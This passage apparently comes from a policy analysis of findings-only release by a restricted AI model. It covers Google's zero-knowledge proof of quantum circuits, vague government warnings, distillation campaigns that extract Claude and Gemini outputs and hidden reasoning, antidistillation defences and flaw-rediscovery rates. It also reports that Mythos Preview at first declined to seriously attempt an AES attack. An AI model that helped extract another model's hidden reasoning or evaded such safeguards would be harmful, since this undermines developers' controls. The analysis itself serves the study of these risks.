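The proof covers one step, called point addition, which accounts for most of the resources the whole computation needs. Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on 9,024 test inputs and counts the resources it uses. The program finishes only if every answer is right and the counts stay within stated limits. Google ran the program on its own circuit, using software that produces a short proof that the run took place as described, and also published a hash of the circuit. The test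 inputs are derived from the circuit, so Google could not pick inputs that the circuit happened to get right.

If a circuit gives a wrong answer on a share f of all inputs, it passes the test with probability

(1 − f)^9024.

For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 this is about 0.0001, and for 1 in 100 it is practically zero. Google could have made small changes to a faulty circuit and tried again with fresh inputs, so the test does not rule out a very low error rate. Such a rate would hardly matter, because Shor's algorithm works even if the step occasionally fails.

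Babbush and colleagues admit that the statement reveals two facts about their method that experts would have assumed anyway. The proof confirms the size of the circuit for point addition but not the headline figures of 500,000 qubits and a few minutes, which also depend on assumptions about future hardware. Symbolic Software (2026), an outside reviewer, considered the proof a reasonable answer to a disclosure problem with no good precedent.

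The checking program had bugs. On 17 April, the security company Trail of Bits announced in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that it had produced a valid-looking proof of a better circuit that did not exist. Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims, but for two weeks nobody could have told a genuine proof from a forged one. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to software and the people who write it. It added that the proofs cannot replace eventual disclosure, because other researchers can't build on a method they can't see.

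### Two months of secrecy

Google's circuits stayed secret for two months. On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published his own in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits needed slightly more qubits than Google's but about 10% fewer Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time.

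*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later open contest in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents improved a public circuit step by step, with a program checking each entry. The contest ranked entries by the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was more than 50% below that of Google's circuit. The best-scoring circuit solved a slightly easier version of the task, so Long and colleagues also built one suited to the full algorithm. The table uses that version, which scores about a third below Google's. The counting rules still differ somewhat between the three sources.

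| Circuit for point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Secret |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Secret |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Public |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Public |
| ECDSA.Fail, version for the full algorithm | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Public |

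Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both Google's paper and the report on the contest, so at least one person involved in withholding the first circuits helped develop better ones in public.

Craig Gidney, who found the original improvement at Google, had expected the secret to last less than a year. Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the group had published the key idea four months before the proof, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read the group's earlier papers and combined them. A zero-knowledge proof could therefore probably protect an idea for longer than it did in Google's case if its discoverers had never hinted at the idea.

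Gidney's other reasons apply more widely. Announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and he says the contest was a direct result of the paper. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, since nobody has to worry that the search is hopeless. And criminals or governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the details. He concluded, "We should just publish openly", two months after his colleagues had urged other research teams to follow their example.

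The attention problem may be worse for findings made by AI. When a laboratory announces that its model has solved a problem, rivals can set their own models to work on it the same day. An announcement of a software flaw would normally have to name the program, so attackers would know where to search.

The secrecy was never seriously tested, because no attacker has a quantum computer that could run the circuits. Defenders got the figures they needed in March, and Schrottenloher's open design also let them inspect how the attack would work. Ivezic (2026), who runs a consultancy that advises on such risks, argues in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that the open design finally let security teams use the estimates with confidence.

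### Warnings without details

A warning alone gives outsiders no text or proof to check. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use.

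Engineers immediately tried to work out what lay behind the guidance. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several of their reactions. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He thought that RSA (an older method) and a larger elliptic curve might still do as stopgaps, and that the main post-quantum standards were fine. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a significant threat only with great progress in quantum hardware, and there was no mention of such progress in the guidance.

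Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, had been briefed and said he could not yet give all the details. He advised assuming that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. A company that relies on RSA could therefore read on the same day that RSA might be adequate for now and that it should assume the warning covered it, with no way to find out which was right.

The urgency was also hard to judge. The NSA called for immediate action, while British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat". Both can be right, because replacing cryptography takes years and, as the NSA pointed out, adversaries already store encrypted data to read later. But an administrator with a limited budget needs to know whether to spend it this month or over the next three years. Hours after the guidance, four Bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the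 currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer types of address. Their owners may have been reacting to the guidance, though nobody has confirmed this.

Vagueness also lets rumours spread. Before Anthropic published its paper in November, Aaronson had heard many claims of more serious discoveries, which he could neither trace nor rule out. Since the result posed no imminent danger, he did not understand why the company hadn't released the paper once the rumours started.

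A warning is most useful when the remedy doesn't depend on the details. The NSA's readers could start moving to post-quantum methods without knowing what the companies had found. Users of a flawed program, though, usually need to know which program and version is affected before they can update it or switch it off. Even when the remedy is clear, recipients have to take the warning on trust, because they can't easily tell it from a mistaken or self-interested one.

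## Whether published outputs pass on the model's ability

Rivals can learn from even a warning without details that a model has found something serious, and they can learn much more from patches, proofs and write-ups. The fourth premise is that these outputs still don't pass on the model's ability.

A restricted model's published work shows outsiders that a task is possible, and a developer cannot publish a finding without revealing this. Gidney thought that knowing the task was possible made Google's secret circuits easier to rediscover. Outsiders can also learn how to get a model to do the task, including the prompts, the supporting tools and the way to divide the work among several copies of the model. This helps only people who already have a capable model. The ability itself can spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's outputs.

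### What a student model learns from

In distillation, a student model trains on answers written by a stronger model, the teacher. For each question x and teacher's answer y, training adjusts the student so that it becomes more likely to write y. Over the whole set of examples, the student minimises

−Σ log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the student writes y in reply to x. If the examples are varied enough, the student also starts to answer new questions as the teacher would. Laboratories routinely use this method to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

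An answer usually teaches more if it includes the reasoning behind it. Suppose a model searches a million lines of code and names one faulty line. Identifying that line takes only about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million, and the answer doesn't show how the model ruled out the others. A real report adds the cause of the fault and often a repair, but leaves out most of the search. A reasoning trace records guesses, checks and dead ends in order, so a student model can learn each step. This is why OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users, and its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that extracting this reasoning can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

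The learner also benefits from choosing the questions, because it can ask about whatever its own model does badly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which gave DeepSeek a training signal as well as text to copy. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. People who read published findings can't ask the model anything, and they see only the problems that the developer chose.

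### When a thousand examples are enough

Two results from 2025 seem to show that a student model needs very few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and paired each with a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini. After training on them, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family solved 15 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, up from 8. Training on all 59,000 questions they had collected raised the score only to 16. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 817 examples, and it scored 57% on the same competition.

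By that measure, the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent to open-source maintainers by November would be more than enough. But the examples in both experiments included the reasoning, and the student model already knew a lot of mathematics. Ye and colleagues think their examples mainly showed the model how to use knowledge from its earlier training. When they gave the same examples to an older Qwen model of similar size, it solved only about 10% of the competition problems.

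Distillation can also give a student model abilities it lacked, but the best-known example used far more data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that a model distilled from R1 could solve problems that its base model had failed to solve even after many attempts.

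The argument that models trained on published outputs already had the ability is only partly reassuring for a developer with a restricted model. Its strongest rivals have models with a lot of software knowledge that may only need training in how to search persistently, and a thousand good traces might be enough for that. The developer should therefore worry more about releasing a small set of traces than a large number of finished reports.

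### Copying through paid services

The laboratories themselves report distillation involving much larger volumes. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The same month, Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to extract its models' outputs.

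Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Users normally see only a summary. The breadth of the questions suggested that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning traces. It has seen such attempts from companies and researchers around the world, so the practice isn't limited to Chinese laboratories.

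The reported volume of extraction from Claude rose during 2026. In June, Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reported Anthropic's accusation that operators linked to Alibaba had extracted 28 million responses. By September, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported 151 million exchanges in an Alibaba operation aimed at the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The two figures may cover different periods or campaigns, so they don't prove a fivefold increase.

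OpenAI described a campaign that was smaller but harder to spot. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, or about four each. Anthropic's February figures average nearly 700 exchanges per account. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it stopped the operation. It blamed people working for Moonshot for the core of the campaign but, as Johnson noted, published no technical evidence.

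The NSA, CISA and FBI backed the general accusation in a joint American advisory in September 2026, which named six companies and called distillation the core of their model development. These accounts still come from companies with a commercial interest and from the government of a rival country. Anthropic also uses its figures to argue for controls on chip exports. The counts measure how much data the companies may have collected, but not how much it improved their models.

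One programming task can take many exchanges, so the exchanges are not directly comparable with the worked examples in the 2025 experiments. The differences in scale are still large enough to matter.

| Outputs | Number | Reasoning traces | Who chose the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's reported use of Claude | 151 million exchanges | Sought | The learner |
| Moonshot's reported use of Claude | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Sought later | The learner |
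| DeepSeek's reported use of Claude | Over 150,000 exchanges | Sought | The learner |
| Campaign against Gemini | Over 100,000 prompts | Sought | The learner |
| *s1* | 1,000 examples | Included | The learner |
| *LIMO* | 817 examples | Included | The learner |
| Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers | 5,087 reports | Not normally part of a report | Anthropic |

DeepSeek, the smallest of the three users of Claude in the table, still collected about 30 exchanges for every report Anthropic sent. Most of those reports are private. Rivals can study the patches and advisories that follow, but Anthropic knew of only 629 patches by November.

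A rival could also use the published flaws as practice problems with known answers, so that a model learns by trial and error instead of by imitation. But the public record already contains plenty of such problems. Mosk's data alone include more than 176,000 CVE records, compared with 230 for Anthropic's open-source findings. The extra problems may be harder than average, but they are unlikely to make much difference. The fourth premise therefore holds well for ordinary patches and reports.

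### The public version of a restricted model

The models a developer sells may pass on much more of a restricted model's ability than its published outputs do. All the models that the American advisory lists as copied by DeepSeek and Moonshot were available to the public. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable, the public counterpart of Mythos, has filters that block most security work but not general programming and reasoning, the skills that make Mythos good at finding flaws.

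Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, of distilling the security abilities of leading American models. Anthropic has also warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos in hacking ability, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. If both claims are right, a company came close to the ability of a restricted model with the help of data from other models. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of GLM-5.3's ability comes from distillation and how much from its own work. An earlier version, GLM-5.2, was already only four to seven months behind the best closed models on security tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

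Findings-only release makes the model's ability harder to copy than structured access does. A dishonest partner with access to the model could ask it thousands of questions and train another model on the answers, whereas a maintainer who receives only a report cannot question the model.

### Making outputs harder to learn from

The simplest defence is to withhold the reasoning. Google shows summaries, OpenAI hides the full text, and Anthropic has restricted access to Claude's reasoning. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, as a result, 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) reach distillers. This matches Anthropic's early estimate that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and even a 99% cut would leave a campaign the size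 of Alibaba's with 1.5 million exchanges. That is 1,500 times the number of examples in *s1*, though many of the exchanges would lack the reasoning that made the *s1* examples useful.

Developers can also change the text so that a student model learns less from it. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues made a teacher model choose plausible words that would make a student trained on them worse at mathematics. The stronger they made this effect, the more accuracy the teacher lost. In *DOGe* (2025), Li, Tan and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a model. Its answers stayed accurate, but students trained on them did much worse.

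Such methods are now in use. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions real-time defences that can degrade a student model's performance, and the American agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. The agencies also report that distillers run quality checks to detect countermeasures. Developers may also mistake legitimate users for distillers. A security researcher who sends many similar requests could receive a worse patch without knowing it.

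A developer can't safely degrade a finding in this way, because maintainers need patches that work and mathematicians need proofs in which every step is correct. But the developer can leave the model's search out of the report without making the result less useful. The reports that Anthropic's reviewers write for maintainers already omit the search, so they lack much of what a student model could learn from.

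### A release with the reasoning attached

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) presents improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The attacks did not endanger systems in use. In July 2026, Anthropic published the prompts for the AES result and a document with the reasoning from the session in which Mythos Preview produced the main idea for the attack. This makes the release a harder test of the fourth premise than a software patch would be.

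Readers learned from the release that the task was possible, and the model's own belief about this had affected how hard it tried. At first Mythos Preview would not seriously attempt AES because it considered an improvement impossible, and its first runs ended with explanations of why there was nothing to find. A researcher then told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, and it rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. Anyone can now point to a published success when a model gives up. Future models will probably also learn about the result from their training data, and may need less persuading.

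The know-how was surprisingly simple. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three substantive prompts. They told the model not to settle for easy findings or switch to another cipher, and contained no cryptographic ideas. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Willison (2026) called the prompts the best part of the article and noted that the main human contribution was encouragement. The researcher had also built software that let the model propose ideas and test them by experiment.

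Since a user needs so little know-how, keeping that know-how secret would protect little. The result depended mainly on the model, which wrote about a billion tokens on the AES problem, and on roughly $100,000 worth of computing. Someone who copies the prompts into a much weaker model will probably get a confidently worded report that contains no new attack, and would have trouble telling whether it was right. Mythos Preview found the improved attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

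The trace is the only part of the release that could help a rival distil the model's ability. It includes ideas the model rejected, which the finished paper would normally leave out, and shows how the model built on criticism from earlier sessions. A human researcher can learn a lot from one such document, and a rival could show it to a model as an example. But publishing it was a small risk, because it covers one session on one problem, compared with the thousand traces in *s1*. If Anthropic attached a trace to every finding, it would soon have published a training set for the abilities it wants to withhold.

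Anthropic also worked with academics on CryptanalysisBench, a public set of ciphers for testing how well language models can attack them. The benchmark may help rivals more than the trace does, because a developer can use a good test to see which changes improve its model. It also helps designers find weak ciphers before anyone uses them and lets outsiders track how fast models are improving.

### Sharing the tools of Project Glasswing

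In May Anthropic also began to share know-how about software flaws. Qualifying customers could get, on request, the tools that Anthropic and its partners had used with Mythos Preview. One tool maps a program, starts several copies of the model to search it, sorts their findings and writes reports. Another identifies the parts that attackers are most likely to target, so the model can start there. Anthropic also shared sets of instructions for repeated tasks. The tools and instructions were meant to help customers get better results from public models without a long set-up.

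Shevlane's objection to selective publication applies to these tools because Anthropic can't take them back. Cisco went further and published its own specification for such a system, which attackers can also read. Cloudflare's results with other leading models suggest that such tools matter.

How much ability Anthropic gave away by sharing its tools depends on whether the skill lies mainly in the model or in the system around it. If it lies mainly in the system, the tools could give others much of what Anthropic hoped to restrict by withholding the model.

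### Recognising a bug and finding one

In April 2026 the security company AISLE argued that the system matters more than the model. AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws, so it competes with Anthropic. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, took flaws from the Mythos announcement, isolated the relevant code and showed it to small, cheap models. All eight recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them used only 3.6 billion of its parameters (the numbers that make up a model) at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

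The models did much worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. One recovered the whole published explanation, another recovered most of it, and a third called the code robust. After a reader questioned the FreeBSD result, Fort also showed models the repaired version of the code. In 19 attempts across seven models, they correctly called it safe only six times. A model that reports a flaw in everything would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test. The models had named the right kind of fault, so the result has some value, but it is little evidence of whether they could find the flaw in a large program.

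A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (separate blocks of code), and one of them contains a serious flaw. A model always recognises the flaw but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound functions. It will report about 501 flaws, and all but one will be false alarms. A person or another program then has to find the real one.

Semgrep, which also sells security tools, tested the difference in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by giving five models eight attempts at each of the two flaws, first with the whole file and then with only the relevant function.

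| Task | Result with the whole file | Result with only the relevant function |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD flaw | One of 40 attempts put the right function first, with an incomplete explanation | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 named at least two of the three causes in 14 of 16 attempts; Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all eight |
| FreeBSD flaw | Two of 40 attempts put the right function first, with an incomplete explanation | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the type of flaw in all 24 attempts |

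Even the whole file was a large hint, because a real search has to choose among many files. But Semgrep used a single simple prompt, and a well-designed system would probably have got more out of the same models. Semgrep found that it helped to pick out suspicious code with conventional software first. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) concluded from tests with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 that the main building blocks were already public, but making them work reliably was still hard.

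Fort admits that he gave his models the right function and often a hint, so their results are an upper limit on how well they would do alone. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* makes the same objection and notes that many sceptics cited Fort's article as evidence against Anthropic's claims. Fort replied in a comment there that critics were confusing these small experiments with AISLE's full system, which does find unknown flaws. He argues that a good system can narrow the search, run cheap models over everything and filter out the false alarms.

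AISLE's record gives this argument some support. By April it had used various models to find all twelve flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE later counted three FreeBSD flaws each for itself and Anthropic in the same release cycle. But three is a small number, AISLE chose the comparison, and either company may have had undisclosed findings. AISLE also had months of experience with its system, which a newcomer could not get from reading a specification.

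Fort's experiment is most relevant to findings-only release as a test of what happens after publication. A published patch shows readers which code to examine, much as Fort did for his models, and even a cheap model can often explain what was wrong with that code. This adds to the doubts about the third premise. It doesn't contradict the fourth premise, because a model that can explain one published flaw still has to find the next one. A detailed write-up can help it look for the same mistake in other programs, but not for unrelated kinds of flaw. Companies such as AISLE learned how to search without Anthropic's findings, and the more such companies there are, the less the restriction on Mythos can achieve.

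## How soon others find the same flaws

Companies that have learned to search without a restricted model may find flaws that the model has already found. Security researchers call it rediscovery when someone independently finds a flaw that another party already knows. The fifth premise is that rediscovery does not happen soon. An embargo protects users only until an attacker finds the flaw too, so the premise holds if rediscovery usually takes longer than the repair.

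### Two estimates from 2017

The best-known estimate comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Ablon and Bogart used records that a group of vulnerability researchers shared, covering more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the stockpiled flaws in the median year, 0.87% in the median 90-day period, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

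*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public bug records instead. Of the more than 2,600 flaws it examined, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7% were reported by two independent parties before becoming public. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but the encryption library OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws. The paper's first version gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates filed by Google's own automated tests. Ozment had earlier found a rate of just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins.

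The two 2017 studies disagree partly because they cover different finders. RAND's source looked for flaws it could turn into exploits, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people search in different places and with different methods than people who report bugs. Many of the finders in Herr and colleagues' study used similar or even identical tools. Both studies also miss some rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until a patch came out, since few people report a flaw after it is fixed. RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only once it became public, so it missed adversaries who find flaws and keep quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry most about these adversaries.

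The gap between the studies may also be smaller than it looks. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became known. If the risk of discovery were constant, a flaw would have about a 13% chance of becoming known each year, close to the figure from the bug records. Their lower figure, 5.76%, is the median of yearly figures that varied widely.

### From a yearly rate to an embargo

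If the chance of rediscovery is r per year and the risk is constant, the chance of rediscovery within t days is

1 − (1 − r)^(t/365).

The last column of the table applies this to the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent to open-source maintainers by November 2026.

| Rediscovery per year | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Reports affected in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.5% | 1.4% | About 70 |
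| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 1.1% | 3.3% | About 170 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 5.5% | 16% | About 800 |

At RAND's rediscovery rate, a 90-day embargo is fairly safe, and cutting it to 30 days lowers the chance that someone else finds a flaw during the embargo by less than one percentage point. At a rate of 50% a year, someone else finds about one flaw in six before day 90, and the shorter embargo avoids about two-thirds of those cases.

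But the risk is probably not constant. In the Chrome and Android records, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. If that share holds for Android alone, other people found about 13% of its flaws in the first month, while the formula gives 2%. Some of this early peak exists because the count stops when a patch appears, but people also tend to search the same code at the same time. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for about three years, and then two teams found it within days of each other.

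Rescorla asks whether to tell the vendor about a flaw at all. The answer depends on the chance that attackers will ever find it. If RAND's figure of 40% over 14 years is a fair guide to that chance, telling the vendor is worthwhile when secret attacks would do more than 1.5 times as much damage as the attacks that follow publication. The case for disclosure was therefore fairly good even before AI made searching cheaper.

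### Duplicate reports in 2026

Nobody has yet repeated these studies for AI-assisted finders, but maintainers have described receiving duplicate reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, the Linux developer Greg KH wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. He was replying to Clemens Lang of Red Hat, who had seen independent groups report the same flaw during an embargo.

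Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, was the only contributor to the same discussion who gave a number. He estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once. If all the duplicates arrived within 90 days, the chance of rediscovery would be about 80% a year, assuming a constant rate. That is far above anything in the 2017 studies, but it is based on one developer's impression of one project, and he did not say how far apart the reports were.

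More people are also searching for flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders credited in CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. In October three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks.

Experiments suggest that some flaws are much more likely to be found again than others. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, had models scan the same code five times. Of the flaws that a model reported and the company's own scanner also flagged, 85% appeared in all five scans. Of the models' other reports, 14% appeared in all five scans and half appeared in only one. Some of these other reports were probably false alarms, which would fit Bagnall's remark that invalid reports differ from one another. Others may be real flaws that a second finder would easily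 miss.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* shows a similar spread. Three models, given the right file, made 54 attempts at six flaws linked to Mythos Preview and succeeded six times, four times on one FreeBSD flaw and twice on one in the video software FFmpeg. GPT-5.5 also found a second FFmpeg flaw while looking for the first, but no model found the other three. The test probably understates what public models could do, since the model it calls Claude Opus 4.7 has the identifier of a model from May 2025.

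In *HoF-Bench* (2026), models below the frontier rediscovered most of a set of real flaws first found by AI, though no single run found most of them. Four scans found about 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one scan, and splitting the scans among different models found even more because each model missed different flaws. One curious user is therefore unlikely to rediscover a particular flaw, but a well-funded attacker who runs several models many times has a good chance.

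Maintainers see duplicates only from people who report what they find. Records of attacks give a rough check on flaws found by people who don't. Lbath and colleagues found that, of the flaws CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, 24% to 30% were on the list by the day the record appeared. That share showed no trend from 2022 to 2026, though it should have risen if attackers were finding many more embargoed flaws. But the data for 2026 cover only records published by mid-July, and CISA can list only attacks that someone has noticed.

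### How long the lead lasted

A flaw that only a restricted model can find won't be rediscovered until another model can find it too. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* compiles the spring 2026 evaluations of Mythos Preview. The main ones come from the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Test | Mythos Preview | Other models |
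|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of attack goals reached (CAISI) | 57.2 | GPT-5.5: 40.7; Claude Opus 4.8: 38.1; GLM-5.2: 21.4 |
| Working exploits for 898 real flaws (academic benchmark) | 157 | GPT-5.5: 120 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack (UK institute) | 22 | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 |

Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the British institute's expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. It was the first model to complete the simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. It beat GPT-5.5 by about 40% on ExploitBench and by about 30% on the 898 flaws.

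The first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview was probably GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 14 August, 129 days after Mythos Preview was announced, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai first gave access only to selected security partners, then released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with them. When Anthropic tested both models on flaws in browser engines, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference too small to show that either was better.

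Another result supports the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 has developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each release came out. The best public model in the June test by Xiao and colleagues produced only two Firefox exploits.

The first match by a publicly available closed model is harder to date. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in June, but *Behold Mythos!* notes that the company tightly limited what users could do with it. In Z.ai's own tests, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. A public model had therefore probably caught up by August at the latest, though filters blocked most users from much of that ability.

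Other estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from four months to more than a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Open-weight delay |
|---|---|
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's comparison of cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Twelve security benchmarks (Lbath and colleagues) | About 8 months |
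| First documented unaided discovery in real software, with most results correct (same survey) | About 10 months |
| The same, with results as reliable as an expert's | About 14 months |

The last two figures are the longest because they include the time it takes for somebody to use a model on real software and publish the results. Lbath and colleagues treat them as upper limits. Figures based on benchmarks can be too short, since a company can train for the kind of task a benchmark contains. Mythos Preview has shown expert reliability on code that people had already examined for years, and by early November Lbath and colleagues had found no public or open-weight system that had done the same. GLM-5.3 may also owe part of its progress to copied outputs.

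A lead of about 130 days is shorter than the 168 days of early access that worked best in the game by Landolt and colleagues. It is longer than a 90-day embargo, but flaws found late in the lead get less than 90 days of protection. Suppose a restricted model finds flaws at a steady pace for 130 days, and then a rival can find them all. Only the flaws from the first 40 days, about 31% of the total, are protected for a full 90 days. With a 30-day deadline, 77% are protected until the deadline, if maintainers can meet it. The fifth premise is therefore reasonably safe for a hard flaw that a maintainer fixes in two weeks, as wolfSSL did. It is weak for flaws that wait months for a repair, and it never held for flaws that public models could already find.

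### Two unreleased models and one theorem

These delays are measured between a restricted model and models that outsiders can use. Other laboratories also have unreleased models, and a result in theoretical computer science shows how close those can be to the restricted model.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had relied on since around 2000, cleverer methods could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor, so for some fixed δ > 0, every algorithm would need at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. An algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n, refutes the hypothesis.

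On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released such a refutation, found by its AI (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). Anthropic then posted its own. According to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the two companies publishing their results (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

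For about 25 years nobody refuted the hypothesis, and then two companies did so in close succession, presumably because their models became good enough at about the same time. If either company had kept its result secret, the other would soon have made it public. A yearly rate based on the past would have given almost no chance of two refutations so close together. The formula for a constant risk underestimates the chance of rediscovery in the same way whenever several laboratories reach a new level of capability together.

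One famous theorem is not enough to estimate the rate at which others find the same software flaws. Laboratories have good reason to try their best models on well-known problems, while years may pass before anyone else searches an obscure library. Widely used programs and standards are probably the closest parallels to the theorem, and the same two companies have also separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography.

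### Futile or urgent

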